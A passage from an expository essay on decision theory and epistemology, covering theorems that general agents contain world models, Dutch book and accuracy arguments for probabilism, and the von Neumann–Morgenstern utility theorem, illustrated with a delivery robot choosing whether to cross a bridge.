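probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability of success that any policy could have

The number δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible policy's. If the best possible policy would reach some goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. The definition includes nothing about beliefs, preferences or coherence, so the agent need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

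The proof gives a procedure for working out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose the delivery robot starts each morning from its depot, and the bridge has a 60% chance of being open each day, whatever happened the day before. We want to find this figure by watching only the robot. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: first flash its lights and then get across the bridge on *at most* seven of its next ten attempts, or first sound its horn and then get across on *more than* seven of them. The robot can't affect how often the bridge is open, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative, and its first action shows which one it chose.

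If the true probability is 0.6, "at most seven" happens about 83% of the time and "more than seven" only 17%. A robot that acted on a credence of 0.9 would sound its horn and succeed about a fifth as often as it could have, which would violate the regret bound for any δ below about 0.8. In the earlier example, a false credence was harmless as long as it was on the same side of 0.85 as the true probability. Here we can move the dividing line by changing the number seven, so a large error will lead to a bad choice for some value of that number.

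To measure the probability, we start with a low number and raise it until the robot changes its signal. An optimal robot sounds its horn when the choice is between "at most five" and "more than five", and flashes its lights when it is between "at most six" and "more than six". It switches at six, so we estimate the probability as six out of ten. A less reliable robot may switch a little too early or too late, because near the switching point the two alternatives are almost equally likely and either choice satisfies the bound. With δ at 0.5, for example, the robot could switch at five, six or seven, so our estimate would be between 0.5 and 0.7.

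Richens and colleagues prove that for any agent that satisfies the bound, with *n* greater than 1, the error in each estimated probability *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt at the bridge adds two sub-goals, one for setting out and one for the result, and the signal at the start adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. When *P* is 0.6, the formula gives these limits on the error:

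| Depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (10 attempts) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 201 (100 attempts) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2,001 (1,000 attempts) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, but does so even for goals of depth 2,001, we can still work out the probability to within 0.05 from its policy. For agents that are close to optimal and handle deep goals, the limit on the error is tighter and shrinks roughly as δ/√*n* plus a term in 1/*n*.

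The theorem requires much less accuracy about rare events. If the bridge has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing under the robot, then at depth 21 and δ = 0.1 the estimate could be off by about 0.01, ten times the true probability. The robot could treat a collapse as impossible, or as far likelier than it is, and still count as a general agent. This matters if the rare event is a disaster, because the regret bound depends only on how often the agent succeeds, not on how bad its failures are.

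Few real agents satisfy a bound like this for every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that do not. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, giving some agents longer records than others. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. This result is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

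Like the woman ordering pizza, an agent with only one-step goals needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Suppose the robot's whole aim is to be across the river at the next step, and the bridge is the only way over. It should take the bridge whether the chance that it is open is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot work out anything about the size of the transition probabilities from an agent with only one-step goals, even if it is perfect at all of them. The robot with many customers also made one-step choices, but a late parcel could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The goals in this theorem are all or nothing, so the exact probabilities can matter only when goals have more than one step.

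### Chance and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

The bound must be stricter for agents that randomize, with δ below one half. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide between lights and horn. It picks the better alternative half the time whatever the true probability, so it does at least half as well as the best policy, and we can learn nothing about the bridge from its choices. An agent that has to do better than the coin toss must favour the likelier alternative whenever the two probabilities differ enough, and we can estimate the probability from where its preference changes. The estimate is less accurate than for a deterministic agent, because the agent can make up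 for some ignorance by randomizing.

Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be simpler. The agent only needs to choose well between two strings of sub-goals, such as crossing the bridge several times in a row and finding it closed several times in a row. Suppose an optimal robot would rather bet on one crossing than on one closure. Then the chance that the bridge is open, *P*, is at least 0.5. If it would also rather bet on one closure than on two crossings in a row, then 1 − *P* is at least *P*², so *P* is at most about 0.62. Longer strings narrow this range further.

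The result for hidden states is odder because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that can't tell the depot from the bridge can still wander at random, and with no time limit it will eventually make its ten attempts. Its only real decision is its first action, which must choose the likelier alternative, and for that it needs the right probability. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing it. He adds that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick. The result also fails if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world. If everything looks the same whatever the robot does, it can be perfect at every such goal and know nothing about the bridge.

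This last point seems to me the most important limit on both theorems. People usually judge a machine's success by what they can observe, and any training process that rewards the machine also relies on observations. An agent that succeeds by that measure has to track what affects the observations, but the theorems do not show that it must track anything else.

### Is a recoverable model a belief?

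Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They do not show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. The term "world model" is also loose. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people have applied it to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

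A model counts as even an analogue of a belief only if the agent itself reasons with it. Suppose an engineer who knows the bridge well works out the best first action for each of our goals and stores the answers in the robot as a table. We can recover the figure of 0.6 from the robot's choices, but no state in the robot plays the role of a belief about the bridge. If the council repaired the bridge, the engineer would have to correct the entries one by one, whereas a robot with a credence could change one number and all the choices that depended on it would change too. So a good test for a belief is whether new evidence on one point changes the agent's behaviour wherever that point matters.

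Cifuentes observes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table covering all of them would soon be larger than any physical memory. An agent that handles them all must work out its answers from something more compact, and a store of facts about the environment is an obvious candidate. I find this argument persuasive for agents that really are general, but it is not part of the proof. The proof requires only that the agent do well at a small set of goals for each probability, and a short table would be enough for those.

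Researchers can look for the missing evidence inside the system. In a neural network, they try to find internal activity that corresponds to some fact, such as the position of a piece on a game board, then alter that activity and see whether the network acts as if the fact had changed. If it does, the network is using the representation, as the definition of a belief requires. This method can also find beliefs that the theorem can't establish, because an agent may represent its surroundings accurately but plan so badly that it satisfies no useful regret bound.

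The recovered model can also differ from what the agent believes. Suppose a robot's map shows every street ten metres too far north, and its position sensor also reads ten metres too far north. The errors cancel, and the robot delivers every parcel. From its behaviour we would recover a correct model of the town, even though its map and sensor reading are both wrong. The theorem concerns the world in which the agent succeeds, so the recovered model describes that world. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model if we assumed instead that the agent does well by the standards of that model. But this would assume that the agent has a model, which is what we were trying to establish.

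Even a true belief may not be epistemically rational, because epistemic rationality depends on how the agent formed the belief and whether it would revise it. A robot that left the factory with 0.6 fixed in its memory could satisfy the regret bound forever without looking at any evidence, since the probabilities in the theorem never change. It would soon do badly in a changing world. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that agents must have learned what causes what if they cope with many different changes to their environment. This requirement is closer to epistemic rationality, because an agent can hardly adapt to a change unless it responds to signs that the change has happened.

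### Whether evidence matters only because it pays

The usefulness of accurate beliefs may support Quine's view that evidence matters only because following it serves a cognitive goal, such as having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Richard Foley and Robert Nozick, among others, have held views like this. Kelly's passenger is a problem for them because she has excellent evidence of a football score that she doesn't care about.

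An instrumentalist can reply that the passenger does have a relevant goal, since nearly everyone wants to be right about things in general, and that no one can tell in advance which facts will turn out to be useful. Good's theorem supports this reply up to a point. A habit of taking in free evidence doesn't lower an agent's expected utility and sometimes raises it, so the habit would help an agent with almost any goals.

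In a harder case from Kelly, you want to see a film without knowing how it ends, and somebody tells you the ending. You now have strong evidence about the ending, and believing what you heard frustrates your only goal in the matter. If evidence mattered only because of your goals, you would have a reason not to believe it and none to believe it. Yet it would plainly be unreasonable to carry on thinking that the hero might survive. Good's theorem doesn't apply here either, since knowing the ending changes something you care about. The instrumentalist could reply that the habit of following evidence is worth having even though it sometimes spoils a film. But that explains why it is good to be the sort of person who follows evidence, not why the evidence supports this particular belief, which it would do even for someone without the habit.

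An agent can also serve a cognitive goal by ignoring evidence. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) describes a student with a poor school record who believes, against all the evidence, that she is academically gifted. Her confidence makes her study hard, and she gets into a good college, where she learns many truths. If epistemic rationality meant ending up with as many true beliefs as possible, her belief in her gifts would be a prime example of it.

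Foley avoids this result by narrowing the goal to having true beliefs and no false ones *now*, so that later benefits don't count. The paper responds with the example of Larry, who thinks he is infallible about some subject and has put his few mistakes out of his mind. Studies show that people who think this of themselves have many true beliefs about the subject and few false ones, and that they abandon all of these beliefs if they lose their confidence. Larry's false belief in his infallibility therefore supports many true beliefs he has now, even though he is ignoring conclusive evidence against it. Foley could insist that each belief must serve the goal by itself, apart from its effects on other beliefs. But a belief can do this only by being true, and a person can judge whether it is true only from the evidence, so the goal would explain nothing that the evidence doesn't already explain.

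The paper's other argument, adapted from the philosopher Harvey Siegel, is that instrumental rationality depends on epistemic rationality. It is rational for the robot to take the bridge to deliver the parcel only if it is rational for it to believe that the bridge leads to the parcel's destination. If this belief is rational only because holding it serves some further goal, then it must also be rational for the robot to believe that holding it serves that goal. The same applies to this second belief, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, some belief must be rational because the evidence supports it.

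An instrumentalist might stop the regress by saying that a means is rational if it works, whatever the agent has reason to think. But then a lucky guess would be rational, and the woman who drinks petrol from a gin bottle would be irrational, however good her evidence that it was gin. The regress argument therefore seems to succeed as long as instrumental rationality is relative to the agent's beliefs. It does not count against the more modest claim that agents who follow their evidence usually do better.

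False beliefs that help an agent reach its goals are exceptions to this modest claim. Sometimes the agent is just lucky. The robot with a credence of 0.9 does better than a well-informed one on any day when the bridge happens to be open. Sometimes a false belief makes up for another limitation. A rabbit that takes every rustle for a fox will probably live longer than one that waits to be sure. But a rabbit that thought a fox unlikely, and cared enough about being eaten, would run just as fast without the false belief. The student is the most difficult case, because her false belief helps her directly by making her work harder. If she knew how poor her chances were, she would lose this benefit, however well she weighed risks.

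Epistemic and instrumental rationality conflict in her case, but she could hardly make herself overconfident on purpose. To see that overconfidence would help, she would need an accurate view of her own ability, which she would then have to give up. It is easier for someone else to give an agent a useful false belief. An engineer who knows that a robot's planner is too timid might set the robot's credence that the bridge is open slightly too high, so that the two errors cancel. The robot then does better with a false belief, provided the engineer is right about the planner.

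## Why degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability

The robot with a credence of 0.9 that the bridge was open and 0.2 that it was closed valued the long road at 0.935, although the long road was certain to give it 0.85. Its credences broke the rules of probability. *Probabilism* is the view that rational credences obey these rules. One argument for it is that an agent whose credences break the rules will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Another is that some other credences would be closer to the truth than the agent's, whatever the truth is.

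### The rules

With *c*(A) for an agent's credence in A, the rules are:

- *c*(A) ≥ 0, so no credence is negative.
- *c*(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't".
- *c*(A or B) = *c*(A) + *c*(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

The last two rules together explain why the robot's credences in an open and a closed bridge should have added up to 1.

These rules concern credences at a single time. Conditionalisation, which Good's theorem assumed, concerns learning. An agent's credence in A *given* E is the share of its credence in E that also goes to A:

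*c*(A | E) = *c*(A and E) / *c*(E), provided that *c*(E) is above 0

This becomes the agent's new credence in A if it learns E and nothing else. The formula gives the robot's credence of 0.5 that the bridge was open after its 90% accurate camera read "closed". Before the reading, the robot had a credence of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 that the bridge was open and the camera would read "closed", and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 that the bridge was closed and the camera would say so. Its credence in a "closed" reading was therefore 0.18, and its new credence that the bridge was open is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

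### A Dutch book

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains seems worth 60p to her, and so does a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. She buys both for £1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she gets £1 back and loses 20p whatever the weather. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 80p, and she would have owed him £1.

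A set of bets like this is a *Dutch book*. Other violations lead to other Dutch books. Suppose a football fan has a credence of 0.3 that her team will win, 0.2 that it will draw, and only 0.4 that it will do one or the other. She will buy tickets on a win and on a draw for 50p in total, and sell a ticket on "win or draw" for 40p. She must pay out on the ticket she sold exactly what she collects on the tickets she bought, so she loses 10p whatever the result.

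Frank Ramsey mentioned Dutch books in passing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea. He proved that if an agent's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses whatever happens. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that this alone is no reason to obey the rules, because agents who obey them might be just as exposed to sure losses. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently ruled this out by proving the converse, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices is sure to lose. This is because when prices are probabilities, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite set of them, whereas a set that lost in every case would have an expected value below zero.

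David Lewis extended the argument to conditionalisation. Suppose the robot plans to drop its credence in an open bridge to 0.1 after a "closed" reading, instead of the 0.5 that conditionalisation requires. Before it looks, it will pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the bridge is open, with the 50p refunded if the camera reads "open". It will also pay 3.6p for a ticket that pays 20p if the camera reads "closed". If the camera reads "open", the robot gets its 50p back and loses 3.6p. If the camera reads "closed", the robot collects 20p, but it now values the first ticket at only 10p and sells it back for that, so it loses 23.6p overall. David Christensen objects that an agent's prices at different times need not agree, any more than a husband's and wife's prices must. But the robot already has its plan when it buys the tickets, so it could work out beforehand that it will lose.

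The step from de Finetti's theorem to probabilism needs three premises:

1. An agent with credence *p* in a proposition should regard *p* × £1 as the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 if the proposition is true.
2. If an agent should regard each of several bets as fair, it should regard all of them together as fair.
3. If an agent's credences commit it to regarding a set of bets as fair, and that set is sure to lose, there is something wrong with the credences.

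### Do credences fix betting prices?

Someone who is £1 short of her bus fare may gamble at terrible odds to get it, so we can infer little about her credence from the price she pays for a bet. The usual reply is to make the prizes units of utility instead of money. But decision theorists normally define utility by a theorem, discussed in a later section, that derives both utilities and credences from an agent's preferences. As Hájek notes, that theorem would already give us an argument for probabilism, so we might not need the bets.

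Brian Hedden raised a more basic objection in 2013. He thinks even an agent with incoherent credences should value a bet as it values anything else, by expected value. Ann has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A 60p ticket on rain would gain her 40p if it rains and lose her 60p if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12p, and she should refuse it. By this rule she should never pay more than 50p for either ticket. One of the tickets will pay £1, so she can't lose money by buying both. She would price the rain ticket at 60p only if she weighted the possible loss by 0.4, as though her credence in no rain were 1 − 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the premise about prices therefore assumes a significant part of what the argument is meant to prove.

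Pettigrew (2018) gives two replies in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. One is that paying for a ticket in proportion to one's confidence also seems reasonable, so an agent may follow either rule when the two disagree. Ann's credences then permit her to buy both tickets for £1.20 but do not require it, and Pettigrew thinks it is bad enough that they permit a sure loss.

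His other reply accepts Hedden's rule and doesn't rely on a Dutch book. Suppose Ann is certain that it will either rain or not, but believes each to degree 0.6. She can have either £1.10 for certain or a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and £1.01 if it doesn't. She values the ticket at 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.01 = £1.206, so she takes it. Hedden's rule may protect her from a Dutch book, but she still chooses an option that pays less whether or not it rains.

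Pettigrew proves that an agent who follows Hedden's rule is safe from all such choices exactly when its credences are probabilities multiplied by some constant, above 0 and no greater than 1. This falls slightly short of probabilism, because someone with credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.3 in no rain and 0.6 in every logical truth is safe but incoherent. To rule her out, Pettigrew imagines Dima and Esther, who both have a credence of 0 that it won't rain. Dima's credence that it will is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. By Hedden's rule, both should pay 99p for a £1 ticket on rain, because neither gives any weight to losing. Dima could surely refuse, so Pettigrew suggests that in cases like this the price should match the credence after all. That would be enough for a Dutch book against anyone who is less than certain of a logical truth. This last step seems ad hoc, but it makes little difference to how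 agents should act, because the person with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 already makes the same choices as someone with 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

### Can fair bets be added together?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might accept either of two fair two-dollar bets but refuse to take both, because he would have to walk home if he lost both. Placing one bet can also change how likely someone thinks they are to win another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less confident about her mood.

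Wolfgang Schwarz avoids the problem by pricing the bets one after another. We ask what Ann would pay for the ticket on rain, and then what she would pay for the ticket on no rain once she owns the first. If buying a ticket doesn't change her credences, and the prizes are in utility, she pays 60p each time. This reply works in most ordinary cases, but it would not apply to someone whose credences were incoherent only about things that her own bets affect.

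Adding up the values of separate bets fails when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells Eve that she may eat as many as she likes, but must leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever else she eats, one more piece is always better for her, yet eating all of them is a disaster. The arguments for the rules above need only finitely many bets, so this is a problem only for a similar argument about adding up infinitely many credences.

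### What is wrong with a sure loss?

Ann can refuse to bet, and most people never meet a bookmaker who knows their credences. She might even profit from being incoherent. If 60p is her fair price for selling as well as buying, a generous stranger could buy both tickets from her for £1.20 and collect only £1. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He answers it by assuming that agents should accept bets that are fair or better than fair. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both tickets at 60p, making the same gain as Ann, but would not buy them at that price and so would avoid Ann's loss.

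The danger of losing money is at best a practical reason to have coherent credences. Christensen points out that if a "Bayesian Thought Police" tortured everyone whose credences broke the rules of probability, having such credences would be unwise, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with them as beliefs.

Ramsey's remarks suggest a better interpretation, which Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt have defended. Together, the two tickets are worth exactly £1 whatever the weather, just like a £1 coin. Ann would pay £1.20 for the tickets but £1 for the coin, so her valuation depends on how the offer is described. On this view, she would be inconsistent even if she never met the bookmaker, who only makes the inconsistency easy to see. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen tries to move the fault from her valuations to her credences. He argues that credences "sanction"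 certain bets as fair whether or not the agent cares to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that credences sanction no bets without some preferences, so the fault may lie in the combination of the two.

An inconsistency is also harder to see when an agent has merely missed a piece of logic. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may sensibly be less than certain of it. A bookmaker could get her to accept bets that guarantee her a loss, but becoming certain without new evidence would make her less reasonable. So probabilism is best understood as an ideal for agents who can see all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

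### An argument without bets

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argued that the Dutch book argument is too practical to justify a rule about belief. He based his own argument on accuracy instead. The most accurate credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood. One way to measure how inaccurate an agent's credences are is to square the difference between each credence and this ideal, then add the squares.

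| Credences in rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

Ann can tell without looking out of the window that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be closer to the truth than hers. We can see why by plotting credence in rain on one axis and credence in no rain on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the truth is at one end of it. Ann's pair is off the line, so she gets closer to both ends by moving straight towards it. Someone already on the line can only get closer to one end by moving away from the other.

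Joyce proved that, under any measure of error that meets certain conditions, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate however things turn out. Later theorems show that no other credences on the same questions have this advantage over coherent ones.

The conditions matter because the argument fails if we add the differences without squaring them. Ann's error is then 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whatever the weather, and so is the error of someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5. No other pair of credences has a smaller error than Ann's in both cases. In *Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, Maher rejects two of Joyce's six conditions as implausible and argues that the vindication fails without them.

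Most defenders now require a measure of accuracy to be *strictly proper*, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects her own to be more accurate than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, but absolute error is not. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects that credence to have an absolute error of 0.48, but expects a credence of 1 to have an error of only 0.4. Absolute error would therefore give her a reason to become certain of rain without new evidence. Joyce argued in 2009 that any coherent credences could be the only rational response to some body of evidence, and that a good measure should not give an agent with such credences a reason to abandon them. This is a serious objection to absolute error, but a sceptic about probabilism can still ask why only coherent credences deserve this protection.

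Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used the same kind of measure to argue for conditionalisation. They proved that an agent should expect its later credences to be most accurate if it plans to respond to evidence by conditionalising.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued for the rules of probability without using bets or measures of error. He assumed that a number can represent how plausible something is, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B would be given A. Logically equivalent statements must get the same number, so the number for "A and B and C" cannot depend on how we group its parts. With some further assumptions about smoothness, Cox showed that we can always rescale the numbers so that they obey the rules of probability.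 His conclusion is weaker than it looks because it allows this rescaling. Ann might say that by "0.6" she means "as likely as not". Her numbers would then become 0.5 and 0.5, and she would have done nothing wrong. The proof also needs a rich supply of propositions, and it can fail for an agent with only a few opinions. Critics ask, too, why a single number should be enough to represent plausibility.

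### Imprecise credences

Suppose the robot arrives in a new town and knows nothing about the bridge. It could have a credence of 0.5 that the bridge is open, but it should have the same credence that a fair coin will land heads, and it knows much more about the coin. Some philosophers would instead represent its state of mind by an *imprecise credence*, a set of credences that perhaps includes everything from 0.2 to 0.9. This doesn't settle which route the robot should take, because the bridge is then worth anything from 0.2 to 0.9, and the long road is worth 0.85.

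The Dutch book argument counts against imprecision only on the assumption that an agent buys and sells at the same price. If the robot pays no more than 20p for a £1 ticket on the bridge and won't sell one for less than 90p, nobody can use these bets to guarantee it a loss.

Accuracy is more of a problem for imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a theorem by Miriam Schoenfield for an agent with opinions about one proposition and its negation. If a measure of accuracy meets some modest conditions, then for any imprecise credence there is a precise one that is just as accurate whether the proposition is true or false. So accuracy alone could never require an agent to have imprecise credences, though their defenders think evidence sometimes does. Jason Konek replies that no single measure should apply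 to every situation, because a measure also reflects how much risk of error an agent is willing to take.

### Coherent but wrong

Suppose a robot leaves the factory certain that the bridge is open. Its credences that the bridge is open and that it is closed are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so no set of bets that it considers fair would guarantee it a loss, and no other credences are more accurate in every case. It can also conditionalise perfectly without learning anything. Its credence that the bridge is closed and the camera reads "closed" is 0, and dividing that by its credence that the camera reads "closed" still gives 0, so even a thousand such readings would not change its mind. A robot that started with a credence of 0.999999 that the bridge is open would think it probably closed after seven such readings, provided that the camera's errors were independent.

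Further rules would exclude some dogmatists. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a betting argument for the rule that an agent's credences should match the objective chances when it knows them. It is less clear whether the aim of accuracy can explain why credences should fit the evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson give the example of someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, every pair of credences that is sure to be more accurate than hers has a credence in heads other than 0.7, so adopting one would mean departing from her evidence about the coin. Pettigrew and Joyce have replied that accuracy can justify rules about evidence too, and Meacham has challenged that reply.

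The factory robot doesn't know any chances, so a rule about known chances would not help it. If the bridge is closed, the robot's squared error is 2, the highest possible. An incoherent robot with a credence of 0.6 that the bridge is open and 0.6 that it is closed would have an error of only 0.52.

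## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its proof

Expected utility combines credences with utilities. The robot's utilities of 1 for a parcel on time, 0.85 for a late one and 0 for none were assumed. It isn't obvious that numbers can capture what an agent prefers, or that the agent should choose by their average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

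### From Bernoulli to game theory

Early writers on probability held that a gamble was worth its expected value in money. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed a problem for this rule, now known as the St Petersburg game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Paul's expected gain is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is infinite. The rule therefore implies that Paul should not sell his place for any sum, yet any reasonable person would happily sell it for twenty ducats.

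Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in a 1738 Latin paper, later translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He proposed that people should value money by its utility to them, which depends on how much they already have. Suppose a very poor man finds a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. He may be wise to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man may be wise to buy it at that price.

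Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's existing wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Paul's place in the game is then worth two ducats to him if he owns nothing, about three if he owns ten ducats, and about six if he owns a thousand. Ten years earlier, the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer had suggested that the utility of a sum might be its square root, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats.

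These answers work only for this version of the game. If Peter instead paid sums whose *logarithms* doubled with each toss, Paul's expected utility would be infinite again. The article *St. Petersburg paradox* credits the mathematician Karl Menger with first pointing out this problem. This problem does not arise if utility has an upper limit. Bernoulli also adopted averaging utilities as his fundamental rule without giving an argument for it.

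By the 1940s most economists had stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity. They thought a person's preferences ranked goods but did not show how much better one was than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numerical utilities for their theory of games, and argued in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that they needed to assume very little more to get them. If people can compare gambles as well as goods, their preferences among gambles determine the numbers. They published the proof in an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

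### The four axioms

Let A and B be outcomes or lotteries. We write A ≽ B if the agent considers A at least as good as B, A ≻ B if it strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B if it is indifferent between them. For a probability *p*, let *p*A + (1 − *p*)B be the lottery that gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise.

When a prize is itself a lottery, only the final probabilities matter. If the robot has to cross two bridges, and each has an independent 0.9 chance of being open, its plan is a lottery with a 0.81 chance of delivery on time. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preferences and Utility*, makes this a separate axiom, nicknamed "no fun in gambling". If an agent enjoys the suspense of a second draw, its outcomes have to include that suspense.

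*Completeness* requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries:

A ≽ B or B ≽ A

To satisfy completeness, the robot must prefer the long road, prefer the bridge, or be indifferent between them, whatever the probability that the bridge is open. If at some probability it had a preferential gap, meaning that it neither preferred one route nor was indifferent, it would violate the axiom.

*Transitivity* requires these comparisons to fit together:

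if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C

Suppose the robot would rather take a bridge with a 0.9 chance of being open than the long road, and would rather take the long road than a bridge with a 0.8 chance of being open. It must then prefer the first bridge to the second.

*Continuity* requires that when one thing lies between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the thing in the middle:

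if A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ∼ *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for some *p* between 0 and 1

The robot prefers delivery on time to late delivery, and late delivery to none. As the chance that the bridge is open falls from 1 to 0, there must therefore be a point at which the robot is indifferent between the bridge and the long road. A robot that refused to take any risk of losing a parcel to save an hour would have no such point, because it would take the bridge only if the bridge was certain to be open.

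*Independence* requires that adding the same possibility to two lotteries leave their order unchanged. For any C, and any *p* greater than 0 and no greater than 1:

A ≽ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C

Suppose the robot's motor has a one in ten chance of failing before the robot reaches the fork between the two routes. If it fails, nothing arrives, whichever route the robot planned to take. The plan to take the bridge therefore has an 81% chance of delivery on time and a 19% chance of no delivery. The plan to take the long road has a 90% chance of late delivery and a 10% chance of no delivery. If the robot would prefer the bridge on reaching the fork, it must also prefer the plan to take the bridge, because the motor is equally likely to fail on either plan.

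Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list of axioms does not include independence. They stated their axioms for "utilities" instead of lotteries, so two equally good prizes counted as the same thing. This assumes that an agent does not care which of the two a gamble contains, and later writers made that assumption explicit as an axiom of independence.

### The theorem

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. An agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if we can assign a utility *u* to each outcome so that, for all lotteries A and B:

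A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B)

By the theorem, these utilities are also unique except for the choice of scale and zero point. Peterson stresses in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* that an "if and only if" claim needs a proof in both directions.

An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Its preferences are complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other, and they are transitive because the order of numbers is transitive. For continuity, the required probability is (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)). For independence, mixing each of A and B with C multiplies its expected utility by *p* and adds (1 − *p*) × EU(C), so the larger stays larger.

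### From preferences to numbers

In the other direction, we start with only preferences that satisfy the axioms and have to find the utilities. We do this by translating every lottery into a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, since such gambles are easy to compare.

By completeness and transitivity, we can rank the finitely many outcomes from a best, *b*, to a worst, *w*, perhaps with ties. If the agent is indifferent between *b* and *w*, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and we can give every outcome a utility of 0. Otherwise *b* ≻ *w*. For the robot, *b* is delivery on time and *w* is no delivery. Let [*p*] be the gamble that gives *b* with probability *p* and *w* otherwise, so that taking a bridge with a 0.9 chance of being open is [0.9].

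We need to show that the agent prefers a higher chance of *b* to a lower one. We can treat [0.9] and [0.8] as draws from the same ten equally likely tickets, where eight tickets give *b* in both gambles, one gives *w* in both, and the last gives *b* in [0.9] and *w* in [0.8]. By independence, the nine tickets with the same outcome in both gambles don't affect the agent's preference. Since the agent prefers *b* to *w*, it prefers [0.9] to [0.8]. The same argument works for any two probabilities.

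By continuity, for each outcome *o* between *b* and *w* there is a probability that makes the gamble exactly as good as *o*. This probability will be the utility of *o*:

*o* ∼ [*u*(*o*)]

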